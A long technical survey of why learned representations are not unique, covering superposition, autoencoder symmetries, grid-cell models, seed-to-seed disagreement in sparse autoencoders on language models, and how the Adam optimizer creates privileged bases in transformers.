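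Without the ReLU, the network behaves like PCA and stores only the k most important features, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it can store more features than it has hidden units if the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

Suppose a model has three equally important features and two hidden units. Let unit 1 compute x1 and unit 2 compute x2 − x3, with b = 0. For the input (0, 0, 0.8), the code is (0, −0.8), and Wᵀ turns this into (0, −0.8, 0.8). The ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the output equals the input. The reconstruction fails only when x2 and x3 are active together. For example, the input (0, 0.8, 0.5) gives the output (0, 0.3, 0).

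If each feature is active with probability p, these collisions produce an average squared error of p²/3. A linear network has to discard one direction, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 without it. At p = 1 they are 0.33 and 0.083. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, and superposition is better below that. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches between strategies in small trained networks when they varied the sparsity and importance of the features.

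Although the model is nonlinear, its hidden units are as arbitrary as those of the subspace rule. Replacing W with QW, for any orthogonal Q, leaves the output the same for every input because WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. A 45-degree rotation makes unit 1, which used to respond to a single feature, respond to all three. Unit 1 then computes (x1 + x2 − x3)/√2, and unit 2 computes (x2 − x3 − x1)/√2.

The rotation preserves the angles between features. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the code. In the example, the directions for x2 and x3 are opposite and the one for x1 is at right angles to both, whatever Q is. Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, with each active 5% of the time, and the directions formed a regular pentagon. They had to rotate the trained solutions into alignment to display them consistently. A researcher can thus study the directions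 of features in such a network, but has no reason to expect them to coincide with units.

Even the arrangement of the features may vary. If all features are equally important and equally sparse, the loss doesn't determine which two become opposites. Weight decay doesn't align the units either, because W and QW have the same sum of squared weights, though *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that it is a good tool for changing the degree of superposition.

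Moving the rectifier to the hidden layer would break the rotational symmetry, but this particular code would no longer work. Unit 2 would output max(0, x2 − x3), which is zero whenever only x3 is active, so the decoder could not recover x3.

### When a nonlinear layer becomes linear

Even a nonlinearity on the hidden units may not be enough to separate the principal components. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Maria Refinetti and Sebastian Goldt studied autoencoders whose hidden units apply an S-shaped function g that passes through zero. The decoder is linear and has its own weights. If the units used the whole curve, the decoder could compensate only for reordering them or flipping their signs. But the network learned mixtures of the principal components under ordinary gradient descent.

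The explanation starts from Bourlard and Kamp's result that, with a linear decoder, nonlinear units can at best approximate linear ones. Near zero, g(u) is about 0.80u, with a relative error of about u²/6, which is 1.5% at u = 0.3 and 0.015% at u = 0.03. Refinetti and Goldt found that the network first learns the principal subspace, and then its encoder weights shrink while its decoder weights grow to compensate.

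In this nearly straight region, the decoder can again undo any rotation. Only the curvature of g could make one angle better than another, and its contribution to the squared error scales with the fourth power of the encoder weights. Refinetti and Goldt argue that every rotation of a solution is another solution, but their calculation treats g as if it commuted with rotations, which by the lemma is justified only where g is nearly straight.

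ReLU autoencoders reached nearly the same state in a different way, with biases that grew until most inputs to the hidden units were positive. Suppose each unit in the running example has a bias of 10. For the input (3, 2, 1), the units then receive (13, 12) if they compute the principal components and about (13.54, 9.29) if they are turned by 45 degrees. All of these values are positive, so the rectifier leaves them unchanged. This does not contradict the lemma, which is about all possible inputs to the layer, including those that cross zero.

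With tied weights, the network with S-shaped units could not shrink its encoder while enlarging its decoder. It remained nonlinear, but its reconstructions were barely better than chance.

An ordered update modelled on Sanger's rule recovered the exact components. On artificial data whose principal components were sine waves, the first unit of a four-unit network learned the leading wave with this update, but a mixture of waves under ordinary gradient descent. Both methods reached the same final reconstruction error. Refinetti and Goldt also trained 64-unit networks on pictures of clothing and reconstructed a sweatshirt from only the first five units. The network trained with the ordered update produced a recognizable sweatshirt, while the one trained with ordinary gradient descent mixed in traces of trousers.

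### Why place cells give PCA no unique answer

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor of a room. Each location has six nearest neighbours, so people usually call the pattern hexagonal. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, asked whether a Hebbian neuron could learn such a pattern from place cells.

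Here, symmetry in the data prevents PCA from finding a unique set of components. Take four place cells evenly spaced around a circular track, each with variance 2, a covariance of 1 with each neighbour and zero covariance with the cell opposite. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 4 and measures overall activity. If the inputs have zero mean across space, this component disappears. The largest eigenvalue is then 2, which belongs to both (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). These are the same wave shifted by one cell, and as with any tied eigenvalues, PCA does not determine which mixtures of them to use.

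In a square arena, the best wave can run left to right or bottom to top, and each version can also shift by a quarter of a wavelength, so four independent eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue. Dordek and colleagues found that the leading eigenvalues came in groups of four or eight. They simulated an animal wandering through an arena with 625 place cells and trained a single output neuron by Oja's rule. Different runs gave different mixtures of waves, most of which looked like square lattices.

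### How non-negative weights favour hexagons

Most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, so Dordek and colleagues then set any negative weight to zero during learning. The patterns became hexagonal, even when the weights began as squares or stripes.

They measured this with a gridness score, which compares the pattern's autocorrelation map with rotated copies of itself. The score is high if the map matches the copies rotated by 60 and 120 degrees but not those rotated by 30, 90 and 150. Over about 1,500 simulations, the mean score was 1.07 with non-negative weights and 0.30 without the constraint. Solving the PCA problem directly, with no neural network, gave 1.13 with the constraint and 0.27 without it.

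Fourier analysis suggests a reason. The squared weights must add up to a fixed total, and only waves near one particular wavelength add much variance to the output. But a wave has negative troughs, so non-negative weights also need a constant background large enough to raise the troughs to zero. This background takes up part of the fixed total without adding any variance, because the inputs average zero.

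Suppose the waves in each pattern all have height 1.

| Pattern | Number of waves | Lowest point of their sum | Share of the budget left for the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Squares | 2 | −2 | 1/5 |
| Hexagons | 3 | −1.5 | 2/5 |

Three waves 60 degrees apart can add up to peaks of 3 with troughs of only −1.5, so hexagons need less background relative to their strength than the other patterns do. Adding weaker waves with shorter wavelengths flattens the troughs and narrows the differences between the patterns. Dordek and colleagues proved that, with these waves added, stripes and squares can put at most 50% of the budget into the useful waves, and found a hexagonal pattern that puts in about 51%.

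The margin is small, and the argument assumes a very large arena and inputs sharply tuned to one wavelength. Non-negative PCA is also too hard to solve exactly in general, so the evidence for hexagons comes partly from numerical searches.

Hexagonal grids depend on the inputs as much as on the constraint. Ordinary place fields, modelled as Gaussian bumps, did not produce them. Grids formed when each bump had an inhibitory ring that made the field's average zero, or when the neuron received changes in place-cell activity instead of the activity itself.

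Even then, the constraint does not determine a unique unit. The lattice can slide in any direction, and in a very large arena it can also rotate, so the starting weights still affect where a given neuron fires. Dordek and colleagues also trained 50 units in Sanger's order. The units fell into two groups with different grid spacings, whereas the brain's grid cells form at least five. The ratio between the two spacings was about 1.4, close to the 1.42 that experimenters have measured between neighbouring groups in the brain.

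### The dispute over networks trained to navigate

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues extended this approach in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) to networks that learn path integration, the tracking of position from one's own movements. The networks receive velocities and must produce the activity of simulated place cells. The theory treats gradient descent as a pattern-forming process, like those that produce spots or stripes in nature. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), the same group reports that networks develop hexagonal grids when their firing rates cannot be negative, whereas Dordek and colleagues had constrained the weights.

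In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that path integration does not explain the grids. They trained over 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimizers and ways of encoding position. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted if just one hidden unit had a high enough gridness score. Networks trained to output coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps never developed grid cells.

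The grids depended on giving the simulated place cells an inhibitory surround of a very specific shape. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells have no such surround and often have several fields of different sizes. They also found that the published papers described the surround as a difference of two equally tall Gaussians, while the accompanying code used a different function. Networks trained on the function described in the papers did not form grids.

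The 2023 account by Sorscher and colleagues answers part of this objection. It aims to explain when grids appear as well as why, and identifies non-negative firing rates and centre-surround tuning as important. On this view, the theory predicts the failures with coordinates and Gaussian bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues did find no grids where the 2019 theory ruled them out, but grids were also rare where it predicted them. In a dense search of that region, only 1 of 1,086 runs scored higher than the networks trained with the function from the code, and two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

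In a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. This is compatible with the brain using grid cells for path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *if grid cells are the answer, what is the question?*, judge that later work has only strengthened that link. The simulations show only that networks can solve the task with many different sets of units, so the task alone does not select hexagonal ones. Much of that selection comes from the tuning of the simulated place cells, as it did for Dordek and colleagues.

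### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

According to another theory, non-negative activity and a penalty on firing can together make each unit represent a separate factor of the input, such as one of the independent causes p and q. James Whittington, Will Dorrell, Surya Ganguli and Timothy Behrens proposed this theory in the 2022 preprint *Disentanglement with biological constraints*, and Dorrell and colleagues developed it further in 2025.

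A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose p and q each have mean 0 and variance 1, and two units compute either p and q or a rotation of them. To keep its activity non-negative, each unit adds a constant equal to the size of its lowest value. A unit's energy use is its average squared activity, which equals its variance plus the square of this constant. The units' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so the network can't save energy by scaling down its activity.

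If p and q are independent and uniform, each ranges from −1.73 to 1.73. Units that compute p and q need constants of 1.73, and their total mean squared activity is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Units turned by 45 degrees can reach −2.45, because both causes can be extreme at once, so they need constants of 2.45 and their total is 2 + 6 + 6 = 14. The code with the lowest total therefore gives each cause its own unit. The sparsity penalty in the earlier example chose the 45-degree mixture for the same uniform causes, because it depended on how often the units were near zero and not on their lowest values.

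The result depends on which combinations of p and q occur. In each row of the next table, p and q are uncorrelated, have variance 1, and are spread evenly over the named shape.

| Region that p and q fill | Cost of units on p and q | Cost of units turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Square with sides parallel to the axes | 8 | 14 |
| Disc | 10 | 10 |
| Square standing on a corner | 14 | 8 |

In the disc, extreme values of p and q never occur together, and the penalty is the same at every angle. Gaussian causes have no lowest value, so strict non-negativity is impossible for them. In the square standing on its corner, p and q depend on each other, but p + q and p − q are independent. The units with the lowest penalty therefore compute the sum and the difference, each of which mixes p and q equally.

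## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same language model

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. One position in a list often responds to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition, which lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder represents each list using many thousands of hidden units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will have a single meaning. Some also hope that a complete set of these units would let them check safety properties, such as whether a model will ever lie.

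These hopes depend on the language model determining the units. If the sparse autoencoder's random starting weights determine them instead, a second training run will give a different list.

### What the loss leaves free

The encoder computes the code z = ReLU(Wx + b) and the decoder returns Vz + c, where b and c are biases. Training minimizes

average of ‖x − Vz − c‖² + λ × (average of z1 + z2 + ... + zₖ).

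The rectifier makes every activity non-negative, so the penalty needs no absolute values. The popular TopK version drops the penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activities for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version allows rotations. Rotating a sparse code generally makes more units active, and Godfrey and colleagues showed that a rectifier allows only reordering and positive rescaling. The standard recipe fixes the length of every decoder column at 1, which also rules out rescaling. For 32,768 units, these constraints remove a family of solutions with over a billion dimensions and leave only reordering.

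### The same data, two random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn a unique set of units. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both autoencoders had 32,768 units and used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

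The units of the two autoencoders were paired one to one to maximize their average similarity, measured as the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner whether the units were matched by encoder weights or by decoder weights, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

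Only 42% of the units were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 units, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. These shared units are not chance matches. The threshold, a cosine of 0.7, corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, but in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a run's units had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Units that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but some unmatched units were also easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, although its cosine similarity with the unit paired with it in the other run was only 0.10.

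Overlap increased with longer training and decreased when more units were active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found an extreme decrease in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Across three runs on Pythia-70m, about 64% of the units in one run recurred in both others when 64 units were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were active.

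### Why removing the rotations is not enough

The units of a linear autoencoder can change gradually from one solution to another without ever raising the loss, but a sparse autoencoder can have solutions that are separated by regions of higher loss.

A network with two units and three inputs is enough to show this. Suppose each data point contains exactly one of three equally common features, so x is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and the decoder has no bias. With λ = 0.1, the best network uses one unit for each of two features and ignores the third, for an average loss of 0.398. There are three ways to choose the pair, and relabelling the units does not turn one choice into another.

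If the two units begin with features 1 and 2, and unit 2's decoder column turns gradually from feature 2 to feature 3 with the best activities at each step, the loss rises to 0.411 halfway, where unit 2 responds weakly to both features. Gradient descent moves toward lower loss, so it does not cross this ridge. With λ = 0, the loss would be ⅓ all along the path. The penalty therefore removes the continuous family of solutions and also separates the solutions that remain.

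These solutions need not have exactly the same loss. If feature 1 occurs 34% of the time and the others 33% each, the loss is about 0.395 for the pairs that include feature 1 and 0.404 for the pair that does not. The worse pair is still a local minimum, so a training run that starts close to it will stay there.

Paulo and Belrose attribute their results to many local optima of this kind. The distribution of their cosine similarities fits that explanation, with one peak at high similarity and another at low similarity. If the second run had only rotated the whole code, nearly every unit would have matched poorly. Separate solutions can share some units and differ in the rest, as when one has features 1 and 2 and another has features 1 and 3.

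### Where rotations can return

The loss has no rotational symmetry, but part of the data may have one. Suppose some of the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and three units pointing 120 degrees apart cover the circle, with one active at a time. The average squared error is 0.29 however the three units are rotated together. If a second run learns the same three units rotated by 60 degrees, each unit has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so a comparison of the two runs would find no shared units.

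Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in 96 TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% reappeared in at most 5%, but these unstable units spanned much the same subspaces in different runs. In artificial data, 80 features with unrelated directions reappeared in almost every run, while 20 features that shared a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

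Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable unit, and Lim and colleagues have evidence that it doesn't. Lim and colleagues expected crowded regions, where many decoder columns point in similar directions, to leave room for rotation. Instead, units with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. Matched units also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they were not accidental matches to a nearby direction. Shared subspaces and separate solutions probably both contribute to the disagreement between runs.

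The disagreement affects reconstruction less than you would expect from the percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable units as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still harmed reconstruction much less than switching off the stable ones. But a safety researcher may be looking for a unit that rarely fires.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

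Changing the number of units also changes what they represent, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they can't be split into simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity using sparse autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 units, trained on GPT-2.

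Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which means moving units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a unit lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller autoencoder lacked that information. If the error rises, the smaller one already had the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new unit should replace the similar units already there. Trying every combination would take too long, so they treated a unit as new if its decoder column had a cosine below 0.7 with every column in the smaller autoencoder. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 units in one autoencoder, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure", were missing from the autoencoder with 768 units.

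Researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder's units could be broken into smaller ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. It described each of the 49,152 columns with about four of its 2,304 units. The column for Albert Einstein split into units for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of these parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original unit from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the columns, so the first autoencoder's units are not simply combinations of them.

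The sparsity penalty encourages units that represent combinations of features. If two features at right angles, each of size 1, occur together, representing them with two separate units takes a total activity of 2, while a single unit for the combination takes only 1.41. A larger autoencoder has room for this extra unit, which lowers the penalty even if the two features are otherwise independent.

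### Higher agreement, and how to measure it

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired the units of separate runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity between the paired units' decoder columns. The average was about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 units on Pythia-160M.

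The average cosine would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.4, so it does not mean that 80% of the units were shared. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their figure shows what is achievable rather than typical. Agreement depended heavily on how often a unit fired. The average cosine was 0.51 for the group that fired least often and 0.96 for the group that fired most often.

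Studies disagree about which architecture gives the most consistent units. TopK autoencoders were among the most consistent in Song and colleagues' comparison, but Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more consistent, with 81% of units stable in a ReLU autoencoder and 52% in a TopK one with about as many active units. But the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%.

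High agreement is still useful, because a plausible explanation of a unit is weak evidence that the unit reflects anything the language model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the units could still score well, but the share of stable units fell sharply.

### When theorems guarantee the same units

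Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on a theorem about sparse codes. It assumes that every code has at most r active units, that the reconstruction is perfect, and that no two such codes give the same reconstruction. This last assumption, the spark condition, fails for the decoder columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 when r = 2, because the point (1, 1) then has two codes, one using the first two columns and one using only the third.

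If the data also include a suitable set of examples, any two solutions have the same units up to order and scale. The theorem guarantees that r times the square of the number of ways to choose r units is enough examples. For 16,384 units with r = 40 active, this bound has over 240 digits. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. A TopK autoencoder with 16 units recovered artificial features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, while the theorem's bound was 940,800. But real sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows the right number of units for a language model.

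Even in artificial data, runs agree less when the number of units does not match the number of true features. With 160 units for 80 true features, the average cosine between runs was 0.77, although each run had found the features well. With 80 units for 800 features, it was 0.60, because there were many ways to choose which features to leave out, as in the example with two units and three features.

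Other theorems relax some assumptions and add others. One in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require the number of features to be known, but it assumes that each data point contains only a limited number of them. It identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that full recovery and uniqueness hold in the limit where features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one.

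Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem that allows for imperfect reconstruction. It covers two autoencoders whose error is below some small bound on essentially every input. The theorem assumes that, for any two typical inputs, the decoder columns of all the units active on either input are nearly perpendicular to one another. It also assumes that the units occur in varied combinations and that their activities vary enough. Under these conditions, the two autoencoders have nearly the same decoder columns and codes, up to order and sign, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero.

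They also prove that identical decoder columns do not guarantee identical codes. For example, two encoders could share all three columns above and still activate different units for the point (1, 1). Nelson and colleagues therefore measured agreement in both decoder columns and codes on Pythia-160M, using 4,096 units with 40 active. They made three cumulative changes to the TopK design. Overlap here means the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

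| Design | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of decoder columns | Overlap of active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty on columns that are far from perpendicular | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Encoder with several steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For TopK, an overlap of 0.398 means the two runs agree on only about 23 of the 40 active units for a typical input, even though their decoder columns look similar. The full design reached an overlap of 0.997 on artificial data made from random feature directions, but on the language model it had the lowest error and the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimization, which would be consistent with separate local minima. A theorem about networks with very low error does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

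### Matryoshka autoencoders

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) order the units much as nested dropout does. For a series of sizes m1 < m2 < ... < k, the first m1 units must reconstruct the input alone, then the first m2, and so on, and the loss adds up all the errors. Their largest autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, had 65,536 units and five nested sizes, starting with 2,048. This orders groups of units but not the units within a group, so the first 2,048 can still be reordered among themselves without changing the loss.

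The aim was to cure feature absorption, not to make runs agree. In a small model trained on children's stories, one unit fired on female words such as "she" and "girl". In a larger autoencoder, a separate unit for the name "Lily" appeared, and the general unit stopped firing on that name. This follows from the earlier arithmetic. If "Lily" contains both a female feature and a feature of its own, one unit can represent the pair with an activity of 1.41, while two separate units need a total of 2. But if the general unit must also reconstruct the input on its own, not firing on "Lily" leaves a squared error of 2 instead of 1, and this extra error outweighs the saving unless λ is above about 1.7.

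On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active units, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.05 for the nested autoencoder, compared with 0.49 for a similar one without nesting. Detecting the first letter of a word took one unit per letter instead of three. The nested version was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

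It is less clear whether the ordering also makes runs agree. In a comparison by Song and colleagues that included a Matryoshka autoencoder, TopK designs without nesting had the highest agreement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting does not guarantee the same features in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that trains one autoencoder to work with several numbers of active units. It raised the share of stable units from 52% to 72%, while the explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

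## Transformers: a symmetric loss and an optimizer that is not

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) justifies training sparse autoencoders partly on the grounds that a language model's features have little reason to line up with its coordinates. Like a linear autoencoder, a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has internal coordinates that can be rotated without changing its output, and it has them in two places. Yet some coordinates stand out in trained transformers. The most likely cause is the Adam optimizer, whose steps depend on the choice of coordinates even where the loss does not.

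### Where a transformer's coordinates can rotate

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector through one matrix, computes something from it and adds the result back through another. Suppose we rotate every residual vector x to Qx, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and change every matrix that reads from it to undo the rotation. Each layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the output and the loss stay the same.

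Without normalization, any invertible map would work as well as a rotation. But most transformers divide the residual vector by its root mean square before passing it to a layer. This rules out shears, which can change the root mean square, but not rotations, which preserve it. In the running example, the code (3, 2) and its rotated version (3.54, −0.71) both have a root mean square of 2.55, while the sheared version (5, 2) has a root mean square of 3.81.

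After dividing, the network usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step does not commute with a rotation. Gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 2) into (6, 2), but if we rotate clockwise by 45 degrees, apply the gains and rotate back, we get (5.5, 4.5). Unlike a rectifier, however, a gain is linear, so we can multiply the gains into the next matrix, set the gains to 1, and then rotate freely. Every trained network therefore still has rotated counterparts that compute the same function, although separate gains can influence which of them training reaches.

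The other freedom is inside the attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others. A head computes a query W_Q x for one token and a key W_K x′ for another, and their dot product is

xᵀW_QᵀW_K x′.

In this plain form, the query and key matrices affect the output only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so rotating both by the same Q does not change the output. The value and output matrices, which carry information from one token to another, can be rotated together in the same way. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, count 580,608 independent directions of rotation in the GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Each of its 144 heads has 64 dimensions and two rotation groups, and each group has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 directions.

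### The puzzle of the large coordinates

Tim Dettmers had reported that certain residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why such values fall on single coordinates. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In an arbitrary basis, a large feature would spread across all 1,280, and each would typically carry about 3% of its size. But a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

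To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues treated the entries of each activation vector as a sample and computed its kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian (3 in their paper, because they do not subtract 3). The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, and so do those of sums of such directions, so the kurtosis should be about 0 if the basis is arbitrary. A vector with a single nonzero entry out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of over 1,000, and a random rotation brings it close to 0. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 0, which fell almost exactly to 0 after a random rotation. A kurtosis of 0 before the rotation would not have proved that the basis was arbitrary, because the features themselves could have been Gaussian.

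Elhage and colleagues then tested three possible causes within the network.

- **Normalization.** They removed the subtraction of the mean from the normalization step and replaced the separate gains with a single one, which makes the step identical in every rotated basis. The model performed equally well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.
- **Rounding in the trained network.** Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. They rotated the trained model's weights at random. The loss rose on average, but by less than it varied between random seeds.
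- **Rounding during training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, either one shared rotation or a different one for every read and write. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly Gaussian.

The model with the shared rotation provided the best evidence. Its residual stream had no unusual coordinates, but they reappeared when the vectors were rotated into the basis in which the layers compute, which is also the basis of the weight matrices that Adam updates. When every layer had a different rotation, only slight tails remained, so a strong effect seems to need many layers that share the same coordinates.

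Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out the alternatives they could think of, but said that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. Caples and Neuhaus later tested Adam directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories and found outlier coordinates with Adam, but no privileged basis in the residual stream with stochastic gradient descent. This is more direct evidence than elimination, though it comes from a very small model.

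### Why Adam's steps depend on the coordinates

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by

−ηm/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction for averages that start at zero, m is the gradient g and v is g². The change is then almost exactly −η if the gradient is positive and +η if it is negative, however large the gradient is.

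Suppose two weights have gradient (3, 2) and the learning rate is η = 0.01. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (3.54, −0.71). The table compares the step an optimizer takes in the original coordinates with the step it takes in the rotated coordinates, converted back to the original ones.

| Optimizer | Original coordinates | Turned by 45°, then turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.03, −0.02) | (−0.03, −0.02) |
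| Adam | (−0.01, −0.01) | (−0.014, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. Adam moves both weights equally in the original coordinates, but after the turn it moves only along the first axis, because squaring does not commute with rotation. The squared gradient is (9, 4), which becomes (9.19, −3.54) when turned, whereas turning the gradient before squaring it gives (12.5, 0.5).

This affects what a network computes as well as how it stores the computation. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example with one input, one output and two hidden units. Suppose the correct output is always zero, and both the encoder and the decoder start with weights (1, 0), so the network multiplies its input by 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one Adam step reduces this factor to 0.81. If both weight vectors start at (1, 1)/√2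 instead, the network initially computes the same function, but one Adam step reduces the factor to about 0.74. One gradient descent step reduces it to 0.81 from either starting point.

Adam does respect reordering the units and flipping their signs, because flipping a gradient's sign leaves its square unchanged and reordering the units only reorders the squares. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report written with an AI model, prove a matching result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. That product has the same freedom as the autoencoder's. Within LoRA's symmetry group, stochastic gradient descent respects every rotation, while Adam respects only reorderings and sign flips.

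Every rotated solution still has the same loss and zero gradient, so Adam can stop at any of them, just as gradient descent can. But Adam can be more likely to reach some rotations than others, whereas gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights favours none.

### Nine optimizers on one problem

Singh tested how much this matters by using optimizers to recover a hidden 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3, meaning that all its rows lie in a three-dimensional subspace. The data were 462 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. The model was a product VW of two 40 by 40 matrices, so infinitely many solutions fit the data, many with rank above 3. Gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions when the starting weights are small.

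The next table gives the mean error over three random seeds, as a fraction of the size of the hidden matrix. Each optimizer used the learning rate that gave it the lowest error among those that fitted the data.

| Optimizer | What it does with the gradient | Respects rotation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Sets all its nonzero singular values to 1 | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Uses it unchanged | Yes | 0.131 |
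| Scalar-Adam | Divides by one scale shared by all weights | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Rescales it with matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | Keeps only the signs of an average | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | Keeps only the signs of an average | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | Divides by a separate scale for each weight | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | Divides by scales built from rows and columns | No | 0.543 |
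| Adam | Divides an average by a separate scale for each weight | No | 0.573 |

The two groups do not overlap even in single runs. The highest error among the runs that respected rotation was 0.313, and the lowest among the others was 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five learning rates that Singh reports, so a poor choice of learning rate does not explain its result.

The exceptions show that symmetry alone does not determine the error. With the learning rate that fits the data fastest, Muon's error rose to about 0.91, well above Adam's. On matrices from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256, Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Signum is not symmetric under rotation, but it recovered all of these larger matrices almost perfectly when its learning rate fell over 40,000 steps instead of 20,000.

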